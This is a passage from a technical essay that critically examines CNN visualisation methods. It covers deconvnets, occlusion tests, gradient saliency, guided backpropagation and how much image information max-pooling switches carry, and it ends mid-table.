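The method's best-known practical success was in finding flaws in AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The network's first layer used 11×11 filters with a stride of 4. Zeiler and Fergus displayed these filters and found that they covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that some seemed to detect nothing. The projections from the second layer contained regular artefacts, which they attributed to aliasing caused by the large stride.

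Aliasing occurs when a system samples a pattern too coarsely. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) explains that the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. A layer with stride 4 records a filter's response every four pixels, so it can represent only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more. If the response repeats every five pixels, the samples form a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, and later layers cannot distinguish it from a pattern that actually repeats every 20. A stride of 2 would record the five-pixel pattern correctly.

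They therefore reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The new first-layer filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were dead, and the second-layer projections no longer showed the artefacts. Classification also improved. The table gives errors on the validation images. A top-5 error means the correct class was not among the network's five most probable classes.

| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
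|---|---|---|
| 2012 network, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned, with more maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The improvement is real and fairly large for the time, but it is much harder to say how much of it came from the diagnosis, because several things changed together. The redesign also raised the second-layer stride from 1 to 2. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014), which describes a similar network, explains that this kept the computing time reasonable. By the third layer, both designs therefore sample the image every 16 pixels, so the redesign only postpones part of the coarse sampling. Krizhevsky's network had also split some connections in layers 3 to 5 between two graphics cards, and Zeiler and Fergus removed this split. They did not report the effect of each change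 separately. Widening three layers, which no artefact had suggested, lowered the top-5 error by another half a point (last row of the table).

The shorter stride might also have helped for reasons unrelated to aliasing, since it gives the first layer about four times as many positions. One could arrive at it without any visualisation. Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013), in *OverFeat*, adopted a stride of 2 as well and justified it simply by saying that a larger one is faster but less accurate. (Fergus was a co-author, so this is not an independent discovery.)

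The projection method itself may produce some of the artefacts. A deconvnet passes its signal back through the same strided filters, and *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows that transposed filtering can create regular patterns of its own. When the stride does not divide the filter width, the filters overlap unevenly and some pixels receive more terms than their neighbours. With 11×11 filters and stride 4, a pixel receives between 4 and 9 terms from each map, in a pattern that repeats every four pixels. With 7×7 filters and stride 2, it receives between 9 and 16, which is a smaller relative difference, and the pattern repeats every two pixels and is harder to see. Odena and colleagues found such patterns in the output of untrained networks with random weights, and they note that the same patterns occur in gradients. They did not examine the 2013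 pictures. But the redesign would have made the projections look cleaner even if the classifier's features had not improved, so the cleaner look is weak evidence that they did.

The first-layer filters, which are visible without a deconvnet, support the diagnosis of aliasing. A large stride does not cause aliasing if the filters blur the image first. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports that adding a blur to the 7×7 first layer of a later type of network made it less accurate, and attributes this to the layer's ability to learn its own blur. Many of the 2012 filters instead picked out very fine detail, which a stride of 4 cannot record.

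Two experienced researchers found a part of the network worth changing by looking at the projections. This doesn't show that the projections are accurate, especially in the upper layers. The fault was in the first layer, two filtering steps away from the pictures where they saw it, and a regular artefact can show up even in a badly distorted picture. A projection from layer 5 passes through five rounds of filtering, and each round discards opposing features.

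### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus tested their layer-5 pictures directly. For each position of the square in the grey-square test, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activation of the layer-5 map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. If the map's projection shows which part of the image activates it, covering that part should lower its activation.

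Zeiler and Fergus display three images in which this happened. In one, a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest map's projection shows the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the map's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and with the ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". They conclude that the projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and they take this as validating their other projections.

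The test supports the first of these claims better than the second. Covering part of an image changes the input and measures the effect, so it doesn't rely on the deconvnet's assumptions. But the test uses only three images and one map in each, all from layer 5 and chosen for their strong response. It also checks only the location. Covering the face with a grey square can show that the face matters to the map, but not whether the map depends on the eyes, the fur or the outline, and this fine detail makes the projections so persuasive. Part of the agreement also comes from the architecture, because the receptive field limits both the projection and the effect of the square.

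The other two images are more informative, since the map and the classifier disagree:

| Correct class | Strongest layer-5 map responds to | Class probability depends most on |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel |
| Afghan hound | faces | the dog |

Projecting the strongest layer-5 activation to find out why the network answered "car wheel" would produce a picture of lettering. The picture would correctly show what activated that feature map, but not why the network chose the class. Zeiler and Fergus explain the mismatch in their Afghan hound example by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps at once. In the 2014 version, they call it a general shortcoming that the method shows a single activation rather than a layer's joint activity. Yet they also write that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image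 are discriminative, because the network learned to discriminate between classes. Two of their three examples count against reading the strongest map's projection that way.

Occlusion can also mislead. In the tiny network that Shrikumar and colleagues describe, setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so covering the inputs one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The same could happen with a photograph of two dogs, where either dog is enough for the label. A grey square also adds edges and a flat surface to the image, which may cause part of any drop in activation.

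Zeiler and Fergus ran another occlusion experiment that is relevant to the dog-face maps but does not use projections. They took five frontal pictures of dogs, masked the same part of the face in each, and recorded which layer-5 features increased and which decreased. They then compared these directions of change between pairs of dogs. If layer 5 represents the parts of a face, masking the left eye should change the features in a similar way for every dog. Their measure of disagreement was 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed masks. Layer 5 therefore does seem to register these parts consistently, as the pictures of dog faces suggest, though five dogs are a small sample. At layer 7 the difference had almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069 for the three parts, 0.073 for random masks).

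Samek and colleagues later tested the deconvnet on a much larger scale as an explanation of the classifier's decision. They projected the score of the predicted class down to the pixels, ranked 9×9 squares of the image by their projected values, and replaced the squares with random pixels in that order. A better ranking should make the class score fall faster. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced up to 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area. The deconvnet's ranking clearly beat a random order on all three collections, and it also beat ranking by the size of the gradient. It did worse than layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the class score among the lower units according to their contributions, including negative ones. Sebastian Bach, one of the co-authors, had helped to develop that method, but the test does not obviously favour it.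 Samek and colleagues attribute the gap to two weaknesses that the 4×4 example also shows. The deconvnet discards negative evidence, and the size of its projected values is not tied to the score they are supposed to explain.

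## 2013 to 2015: unpooling as a gradient, and guided backpropagation

A month after Zeiler and Fergus described the deconvnet, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that most of it, the unpooling and the transposed filtering, was already part of backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Backpropagation computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which one chosen number at the top of a network changes when each number beneath it changes slightly. Training uses these rates to adjust the weights. Simonyan and colleagues continued the calculation down to the pixels.

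For a class c, they start from the score $S_c$, the network's output before it turns its scores into probabilities. Close to a particular image $I_0$, the score is approximately linear in the pixels:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

A large entry in w marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry. For a colour image, it shows the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel.

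Simonyan and colleagues tested whether such maps locate objects by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. An algorithm that segments images by colour then extended these samples to a whole region, and they drew a box around it. They achieved an error of 46.4% without training the network on location labels. The winning entry and their own entry from the year before, both trained with location labels, had errors of 29.9% and 50.0% respectively. The gradient evidently contains information about where the object is, though the colour segmentation also contributed to the result.

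### The derivation, layer by layer

Let f be the chosen activation, $X_n$ the values that enter layer n, and $G_n$ the gradient of f with respect to $X_n$. Backpropagation starts with a 1 at the chosen unit and computes each $G_n$ from $G_{n+1}$, the gradient one layer up.

**Convolution.** Each output is a weighted sum of inputs. Raising one input by a small amount raises every output it feeds by that amount times the connecting weight. Its total effect on f is therefore the sum, over those outputs, of the weight times the gradient at the output. In matrix form, this is

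$$G_n=C^{\top}G_{n+1},$$

which is transposed filtering. The weights are the same for every image, so this step needs no record of the forward pass.

**Max pooling.** A small change to the largest value in a window changes the pooled value by the same amount, and a small change to any other value has no effect. The gradient therefore returns in full to the position of the maximum, and every other position gets zero:

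$$G_n=P^{\top}G_{n+1}.$$

This is unpooling with switches.

**ReLU** computes max(x, 0), which has a slope of 1 where its input is positive and 0 where it is negative, so the gradient passes through wherever $X_n$ was positive. The deconvnet instead passes its signal through wherever the signal itself is positive. This is the only one of the three steps where the methods differ.

The methods also differ in networks that rescale contrast between layers, because the deconvnet skips this step while backpropagation uses its derivative. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both on AlexNet and found that the choice had only a minor effect on the pictures.

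The derivation gives unpooling a better justification than it had before. The zeros that unpooling fills in are correct as gradients, because slightly changing any of the discarded values in the 4×4 example's Y would not change the pooled map. As a reconstruction of the lower feature map, they are only a guess, and a bad one when the map is dense, as Y is.

This holds only while the switches stay the same. In the original example, the gradient predicts that lowering the 2 at (1,3) to 0 would raise the activation by 2. The true rise is only 1, because the 1 at (2,4) becomes the maximum once the 2 has dropped below 1. Simonyan and colleagues' linear approximation has the same limit in every pooling window and at every ReLU, so a saliency map can be exact for small pixel changes but wrong about the effect of removing an object.

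Zeiler and Fergus had rejected as less clear a variant that uses a mask from the forward pass in place of the backward ReLU. The result also shows that this variant is the gradient, apart from contrast rescaling. Mahendran and Vedaldi later stressed that only the gradient has a direct mathematical meaning.

Simonyan and colleagues call gradient-based visualisation a generalisation of the deconvnet because it works for any layer, including the fully connected ones. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeat this description, which is a little loose. The two methods use different ReLU rules, so neither is a special case of the other, and a deconvnet can also start at a fully connected layer.

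### Three rules for the ReLU

Write $R_{n+1}$ for the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above, $R_n$ for the signal that leaves it below, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ for a factor that is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The gradient and the deconvnet use

$$\text{gradient: } R_n=R_{n+1}\,\mathbf 1[X_n>0],\qquad \text{deconvnet: } R_n=R_{n+1}\,\mathbf 1[R_{n+1}>0].$$

Springenberg and colleagues proposed a combination in 2014 and named it guided backpropagation:

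$$\text{guided: } R_n=R_{n+1}\,\mathbf 1[X_n>0]\,\mathbf 1[R_{n+1}>0].$$

It blocks the signal if either the forward value or the backward signal is negative.

The three methods give different results if the lower-left window of X in the 4×4 example is set to zero. The pooled map then has rows (3, 2) and (0, 4), and with the same weights as before (1 and −1 above, 0.5 and 0.5 below), the activation is 3 − 2 + 0 + 2 = 3. Each method starts with this 3, which multiplies the gradient by 3. After transposed filtering and unpooling, all three have the same signals, and only the ReLU remains. The four values in the lower-left window are tied at zero, and software that picks the first sends that window's signal to (3,1).

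| Position | Value in the map | Signal from above | Deconvnet | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1,3) | 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| (3,1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (3,3) | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The deconvnet puts 1.5 in the empty window. The gradient and guided backpropagation avoid this error because the forward mask sets units that were inactive in the image to zero. Only the gradient keeps the −3 at (1,3), where the feature lowers the activation, so guided backpropagation still has the deconvnet's other fault.

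The gradient can also recover the contributions that the deconvnet gets wrong. Dividing the gradient's column by the starting value of 3 gives the slopes 1, −1, 0 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the values in the map gives 3, −2, 0 and 2, which add up exactly to the activation of 3 because the example has no constant terms. Captum's *attribution algorithms*, an overview of the methods in a library for explaining PyTorch models, lists the same product, computed at the input, as a separate method and justifies it by the case of a linear model. With the deconvnet's or guided backpropagation's column, the same calculation gives 3, 0, 0 and 2, which add up to 5.

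The gradient is also the only one of the three methods that is linear. If two units send the signals 2 and −3 back to a position where the forward value was positive, the gradient for their sum is −1, which equals the sum of their separate gradients. A deconvnet gets 2 and 0 at that position when it projects the units separately, but 0 when it projects them together. So for both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, the picture of a class score is generally not the sum of the pictures of the features that make up the score.

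The *Deconvolution* routine in Captum, a current software library, computes an ordinary gradient and overrides only the ReLU step. For the deconvnet, Captum applies a ReLU to the incoming gradient, while for guided backpropagation it applies the ReLU after the forward mask has filtered that gradient. According to the documentation, the override works only if the network defines each ReLU as a separate module. If the network calls ReLU as a plain function, the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient rule there, and a user could easily publish a saliency map as a deconvnet projection by mistake.

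### When windows overlap

Unlike the windows in the 4×4 example, those in real networks of the period often overlapped. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier uses 3×3 windows with a stride of 2, which Springenberg and colleagues describe as typical, so neighbouring windows share a row or a column.

Max pooling the sequence (1, 2, 7, 3, 4) in windows of three with a stride of 2 uses the windows (1, 2, 7) and (7, 3, 4). Both select the 7, so the pooled sequence is (7, 7) and both switches point to the third position. If a unit above has weights of 2 and −1 on the two pooled values, raising the 7 by a small amount raises both pooled values by that amount and changes the unit by 2 − 1 = 1 times that amount. The correct gradient at the 7 is therefore 1, the sum of the two returning signals. Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula for the pooling layer includes this sum over all the windows that selected a position.

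An unpooling routine that writes values into an empty map keeps only one of the two, either 2 or −1, and neither is the correct rate. If a backward ReLU follows, the picture contains a feature of strength 2 if the routine kept the 2, and a blank if it kept the −1.

Adding is right for influences, but restoring the sequence from its pooled values requires writing. Both windows return a 7 to the same place, so writing gives the correct 7 where adding gives 14. The deconvnet fits neither case cleanly, because Zeiler and Fergus describe its signal as a reconstruction of the values, but the signal consists of weights multiplied by an activation. They say only that the switches place the signals in "appropriate locations", and don't specify what happens when several signals reach the same location. In two dimensions, with 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, a quarter of the positions away from the border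 belong to four windows, so up to four signals can reach the same position.

PyTorch warns that its unpooling function may behave nondeterministically when an index occurs more than once. In the PyTorch forum thread *Output of nn.MaxUnpool2d is not unique*, a user who had pooled in 3×3 windows with a stride of 1 called the function twice on the same data and got two different results. A reply explained that the function does not check for overlaps, for speed, and that which value survives may vary between runs. Fixing the random seed does not help, and the only remedy offered was to pool without overlap. MATLAB's equivalent layer avoids the problem by supplying switches for unpooling only if the windows do not overlap, according to MathWorks' *maxPooling2dLayer* documentation.

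A simpler solution for a deconvnet is to use the pooling layer's backward pass, as Captum does. This adds colliding signals together, which gives the derivative. The result may differ from the pictures that Zeiler and Fergus published if their code resolved collisions differently.

### Ties and map sizes

At a tie, the maximum has no unique derivative, because raising a tied value raises the maximum but lowering it leaves the maximum unchanged. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* describes two ways to choose one. For a window of four ones, software usually sends the whole gradient to the first, giving (1, 0, 0, 0). The alternative divides the gradient equally, giving 0.25 to each. Both choices are valid, as is any mixture of the two.

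Dividing the signal equally among tied positions would not correct the deconvnet's error in the example above. The 1.5 in the empty window would become 0.375 at each of the four positions, which still indicates a feature that the image lacks. The forward mask removes this signal under either convention, but it does not resolve a tie between positive values. If a window contains 2, 2, 0 and 0, both 2s are active, and the usual convention assigns the whole signal to the first.

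MathWorks notes that when equal maxima lie on a diagonal of the pooling window, MATLAB and the code it generates for other platforms may record different positions. The pooled values are the same, so the classifier's output doesn't change, but a projection through those switches could differ.

The ambiguity about map size can also cause errors. Unless the user supplies the size, PyTorch's function assumes the smallest one that fits. Each switch is stored as a single number that counts positions row by row from 0. In the documentation's example, a 4×5 map holds the numbers 1 to 20, and its lower-right maximum, 19, has index 18. A 4×4 map has only the indices 0 to 15, so the call fails without the correct size. If the lower maxima had been in the third row, all the indices would have fitted into the smaller map, and the function would have put most of the values in the wrong positions. Backpropagation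 avoids this problem because the forward pass has fixed the size of every map.

### A network without pooling

If unpooling is part of a gradient, a backward method should also work in a network that has no pooling layers. Springenberg and colleagues made such a network by replacing each pooling layer with a convolution. The convolution has the same window size, stride and number of output maps as the pooling layer, but it combines all the input maps with learned weights.

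They made the replacement in three base networks, A, B and C, of increasing size. The replacement adds weights, which might improve accuracy by themselves, so they also trained versions that have the extra convolutions but keep the pooling. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation.

| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network with max pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
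| Pooling removed, larger stride in the convolution before it | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Pooling replaced by a convolution with stride 2 | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Extra convolution added, pooling kept | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

For network C, the replacement reduced the error from 9.74% to 9.08% and increased the number of weights from about 1.3 to 1.4 million. Adding the convolution while keeping the pooling achieved about two thirds of that improvement. The remaining 0.23 points are 23 of the 10,000 test images, and in network A the version that kept the pooling was slightly better, so these results are little evidence that pooling does harm. Removing pooling without a replacement made all three networks worse.

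A larger version without pooling had a top-1 error of 41.2% on ImageNet, against 40.7% for AlexNet, and used about a sixth as many weights. Springenberg and colleagues did not train a matching network with pooling on ImageNet, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

### What the deconvnet shows without switches

Springenberg and colleagues saw the lack of switches as an advantage, since a projection that doesn't depend on an input image should show what the filter itself has learned. For the first three layers, the deconvnet produced a clear pattern for each filter. The striped edge detectors that most networks learn in their first layer appeared only in the third.

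The method produced no recognisable structure in the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to the invariance of the units there. A low-level unit responds to roughly one pattern, so a single picture can represent it. A unit that responds to dogs in many poses has no single best image, and if the picture does not depend on the input, nothing determines which pose it should show.

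That is probably part of the reason, but the ReLU rule must contribute too. With no forward mask, the signal also passes down through lower units that were inactive for the image, as it did through the empty window in the 4×4 example. Each layer adds more such paths. A high-level projection then mixes the patterns of many units, most of which may never be active at the same time.

### Masks in place of switches

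Guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures from the same high layers. The 4×4 example can show how a mask replaces a switch. Keep the map with the empty lower-left window, but replace max pooling with a convolution that has a stride of 2 and four equal weights of 0.5. Its outputs are 2, 1.5, 0 and 2, and the unit above has an activation of 2 − 1.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. Going back down, each window's signal now spreads equally over its four positions. The deconvnet gives the map on the left, and guided backpropagation the one on the right:

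$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.75&0&0\\0.75&0.75&0&0\\0.375&0.375&0.375&0.375\\0.375&0.375&0.375&0.375\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0&0&0\\0&0.75&0&0\\0&0&0.375&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand map consists of uniform blocks, and any image with the same activation would produce the same blocks. In the right-hand map, the signal remains only where the lower map was positive. The lower-right feature returns to its exact position, (3,3), although no layer recorded where a maximum was. In the upper-left window, the mask keeps both the 1 and the 3, whereas a switch would have kept only the 3.

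A mask uses one bit per position, so it can hold 4 bits for a 2×2 window, compared with 2 for a switch. Every ReLU also has a mask, not just the pooling layers. Guided backpropagation therefore still takes a great deal of information from the image, even though it avoids switches. Springenberg and colleagues say that the pattern of active units substitutes for the switches, and *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* later argued that the method essentially recovers the image.

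To compare the methods with and without switches, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in the trained ImageNet network with 2×2 max pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way. The deconvnet failed completely without switches, and even with them it gave poorer pictures than guided backpropagation. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is rather unfair to the deconvnet, because the network had not learned its filters with pooling. As a control, they projected units from the last layer of a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

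They describe the new reconstructions as "significantly more accurate", but the experiment shows only that they are sharper. They compared reconstructions from four images by eye and did not measure whether the highlighted pixels affect the unit. In the 4×4 example, the guided result is cleaner than the gradient partly because it omits a feature that lowers the activation. Some omissions affect all three methods. In Shrikumar and colleagues' two-input network, the gradient and guided backpropagation also assign zero to both inputs when each equals 1, because the hidden unit is then inactive.

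In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) provided all three ReLU rules in one software library and judged guided backpropagation the best because its pictures were the sharpest. They also applied it to four classifiers, with top-1 errors from 41.8% (AlexNet) to 23.4% (ResNet-101), and observed that the more accurate networks gave more sharply focused pictures. They suggested that such pictures can help explain why one network performs better than another. However, the comparison uses only two photographs, and the networks also differ in depth, filter size and pooling, which all affect the masks and switches. The sharper focus could therefore come from the architecture even if the networks relied on the same features.

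## 2014 to 2016: how much of the image the pooling locations carry

Pictures from a deconvnet or guided backpropagation usually resemble the input image, and both methods use information stored during the forward pass. Several groups studied how much of an image this information holds. They tried to rebuild images from pooled values alone, from switches alone and from both, usually by training a second network to do it.

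### When the pooled values are enough

The maps X and Y in the 4×4 example have the same pooled values and the same switches, so it is impossible to tell from these which map was pooled. But that example treats a feature map as an arbitrary grid of numbers. In a real network, all the maps in a layer come from the same image, and with enough of them the pooled values can determine the image even without switches.

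Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and three pooling groups each keep the larger absolute value of two filter outputs:

$$p_1=\max(|a|,|b|),\quad p_2=\max(|a+b|,|a-b|),\quad p_3=\max(|2a+b|,|a+3b|).$$

The image (3, 1) gives the pooled values 3, 4 and 7. Since $p_2$ equals |a| + |b|, the first two values imply that one pixel has size 3 and the other size 1. That leaves eight images, or four if we ignore the overall sign. Only (3, 1) gives a third value of 7, while (3, −1), (1, −3) and (1, 3) give 5, 8 and 10. The three pooled values therefore identify the image up to its sign, and they also identify the switches.

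Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, prove a general result about when pooled values alone determine an image. For an image of N numbers, they divide the filters into K separate groups of equal size and take the largest absolute filter output in each group. If the filter weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution and K is at least 4N, then with probability 1 the pooled values determine every image up to its overall sign. If pooling takes the plain maximum instead, more than 2N + 1 groups are enough to determine the image, including its sign.

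The number 4N comes from counting equations. Suppose two images x and x′ give the same pooled values. In each group, the pooled value comes either from the same filter for both images or from two different filters.

- If the same filter wins in at least 2N − 1 groups, its outputs for x and x′ are equal or opposite in each of them. One of these two cases must occur at least N times. So N random filters all give zero for x − x′, or all give zero for x + x′. Only the zero image gives zero for N random filters, so x′ is either x or −x.
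- Otherwise, different filters win in more than 2N groups. Each of these groups supplies one equation for the 2N unknown numbers in x and x′, and with random filters the only solution is that both images are zero.

The theorem does not cover a ReLU before pooling, which Bruna and colleagues leave out because it needs extra care. It also assumes that filters are independent random draws, whereas a classifier's filters are learned and repeat at every position. There are usually too few pooled values, too. AlexNet takes in 154,587 numbers (227×227 pixels in three colours), and its first pooled layer has 69,984 values, but the theorem would require 618,348. No such guarantee is possible for arbitrary images when there are fewer pooled values than input numbers. While the switches and ReLU masks stay fixed, the layer is a linear map (plus constants), so some different images must give the same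 result.

Even where the pooled values determine a unique image, recovering it may be impractical. If two very different images have almost the same pooled values, a tiny error in those values can lead to the wrong image. Bruna and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on how far apart the pooled values of two images must be, relative to the distance between the images. The size of the groups affects this bound but not uniqueness.

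Photographs and handwritten digits have regularities that make them much easier to recover from pooled values than arbitrary signals. In one experiment, Bruna and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 100 numbers each and pooled the filter outputs in pairs. Their search scales the filter outputs of a guessed image to match the pooled values, finds the image that best fits the scaled outputs, and repeats. It started from a guess based on the ten training digits with the most similar pooled values, and recovered the digits exactly from 130 pooled values, whereas the theorem would require 400. For 16×16 patches of photographs, 330 pooled values gave an average similarity of 0.97 to the original, where 1 is perfect. PhaseLift, a general method that uses no training examples, reached 0.39. Knowledge of what images look like can evidently supply much of what the pooled values leave undetermined, and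 the same is true of every trained decoder described below.

### Rebuilding images without switches

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet to rebuild the image from that layer's activations. To enlarge a map, their networks put each value in the top-left corner of a 2×2 block, fill the other three positions with zeros and apply learned filters. This is unpooling with the same switch in every window, so all the information about a particular image has to come from the activations.

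Training minimises the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original, so the best output is the average of all the images that could have produced the activations, weighted by their probability. Suppose the activations show that a 2×2 window contains a 3 and three zeros, but the 3 is equally likely to be in any position. Guessing 0.75 everywhere gives a squared error of 6.75. Always putting the 3 in the top-left corner gives no error a quarter of the time and 18 otherwise, or 13.5 on average. The network therefore learns to spread the 3 over the window, and the blur in its pictures indicates how much of the image the activations leave undetermined. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) gives the same explanation for why these reconstructions are too smooth.

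The reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked very similar to the originals but lost more fine detail with each layer. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores still showed colours and the rough positions of large objects. The upper layers therefore hold much of the image even without switches, but not its sharp outlines.

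Max pooling doesn't make this loss inevitable. When Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own weights, they could rebuild the image almost perfectly from the fifth layer, still without switches. A network can keep positions by using different feature maps for different positions. In *High-Resolution Semantic Labeling with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maggiori, Tarabalka and colleagues (2016) give the example of one feature for a corner at the centre of the receptive field, another for a corner one pixel to the left, and so on. They point out that this multiplies the number of features and defeats the purpose of pooling. Training a network only to classify does little to encourage this encoding.

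Two further experiments show that such a picture reveals little about a decision. In the first, Dosovitskiy and Brox rebuilt images from the class scores after setting the five largest to zero, and again after keeping only those five. Reconstruction quality depended mostly on the many small scores, even though the largest ones determine the network's answer. In the second, they replaced every non-zero activation in the first fully connected layer with the same positive number, keeping only the layer's ReLU mask, and the reconstruction hardly changed.

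The decoders also add details that are missing from their input. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained similar networks on HOG, a hand-designed description of edge directions, computed from grey images. The networks produced colour pictures, often with the right colours for grass, trees, sea and sky, though the colours were occasionally wrong. A plausible detail in a reconstruction may therefore come from the training images.

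### What-where autoencoders

Zhao, Mathieu and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked What-Where Auto-encoders*, took up the 2007 idea of separating "what" from "where" and applied it to deep networks trained as a whole. At each pooling layer, the maxima go up to the next layer, and the switches go across to a decoder, which uses them for unpooling. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_m\lVert x_m-\tilde x_m\rVert .$$

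The first term is the classification error. The second compares the image x with its reconstruction, and the third does the same for the feature maps at each intermediate layer m. The first term drops out for unlabelled images, so the same network can learn from both labelled and unlabelled images.

To show that the decoder needs the switches, Zhao and colleagues compared unpooling with copying each maximum to every position in its window. On MNIST, with windows from 2×2 to 16×16, unpooling gave clearly sharper digits. But the decoder with switches had more information, since a switch for a 16×16 window has 256 possible values, or 8 bits. In another test, they used a smoothed version of pooling, which records an average position weighted towards the largest values, and moved digits by three pixels. The recorded positions changed roughly in proportion to the shift, while the maxima stayed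 nearly the same.

The extra training often improved classification. On STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy was 74.33%, compared with 57.45% for the same classifier without a decoder. With all the labels in SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the error fell from 5.89% to 4.94%.

On MNIST with only 100 labels, however, the error was 8.71%, against 1.06% for the best competing method. In their appendix, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a decoder can redraw them by putting a 1 at every switch position and ignoring the maxima. Reconstructing the digits then puts little pressure on the encoder to learn anything useful. They believe this wouldn't happen with natural images.

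### Known and fixed switches

Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, attached similar decoders to AlexNet and VGG16. They first kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained only the decoder, so the reconstructions depend on what an ordinary classifier retains. For VGG16, they trained one decoder with the switches from the image and one with fixed positions. Reconstructions from the higher layers were blurry with fixed positions, but the decoder that used the image's switches recovered shapes well even from the last pooling layer. It also worked reasonably well on images unlike the training data, such as cartoons and screenshots of text.

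For AlexNet, reconstructions made with switches looked almost perfect from every layer, even from the 1,000 class scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network's features preserve nearly all the information in the image except the positions that max pooling removes.

That conclusion overstates how much the features contribute. AlexNet's three pooling layers have 122,464 switches, which can hold up to about 388,000 bits with 3×3 windows. This is about twelve times the 32,000 bits that the 1,000 class scores take at the usual 32 bits each. The fixed-switch reconstructions are a better guide to what the features contain, and they were blurry. Zhang and colleagues did not train a decoder on the switches alone, which would have shown how much of the image the switches could reconstruct without the features.

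They then trained VGG16 and the decoders together to see whether reconstruction helps classification. The table gives top-1 errors on the ImageNet validation set, measured on one central crop of each image. They trained both versions with a decoder to reconstruct the activations at every level as well as the image.

| Network | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.05% |
| With a decoder, fixed switches | 27.54% |
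| With a decoder, switches from the image | 27.39% |

Real switches made a large difference to the pictures, but nearly all of the improvement in classification came without them, and they contributed only 0.15 points. Zhang and colleagues call the switches "helpful, but not critical" for classification. A version trained to match only the final image had a lower reconstruction loss than the one in the last row (462.2 against 493.0) but a slightly higher classification error (27.60%).

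### Pictures from switches alone

In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs*, de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues ran the missing control on their own networks. They used 40,000 ImageNet images from 100 categories, resized to 128×128 pixels. The encoder has three blocks, each with two 3×3 convolutions, both followed by a ReLU, and then 2×2 max pooling. The decoder mirrors the encoder with unpooling and transposed convolutions.

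A layer between the two has incoming weights that are all zero, so it outputs a constant for each feature map, whatever the image. The decoder receives no pooled values, and the switches are its only source of information about the image. The first unpooling step places the same constant at every recorded position in a map. In the 4×4 example, the map would have equal values at (1,3), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,1) and zeros elsewhere, for both X and Y.

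In the main version of the experiment, the encoder kept its random initial weights. The reconstruction error cannot train the encoder, because the encoder connects to the decoder only through the switches, which have no usable gradient. The decoder therefore had to learn to reconstruct images from the switches of untrained filters. In a second version, the encoder first learned to classify images.

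The number of filters determines how much information the switches can hold. With eight filters in every convolution, there are 8 × (64² + 32² + 16²) = 43,008 switches of 2 bits each. That is 86,016 bits in total, or 1.75 bits for each of the image's 49,152 colour values, compared with 8 bits per value in the original. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test images, with colour values between 0 and 1.

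| Filters in the three blocks | Bits per colour value | Error, random encoder | Error, trained encoder |
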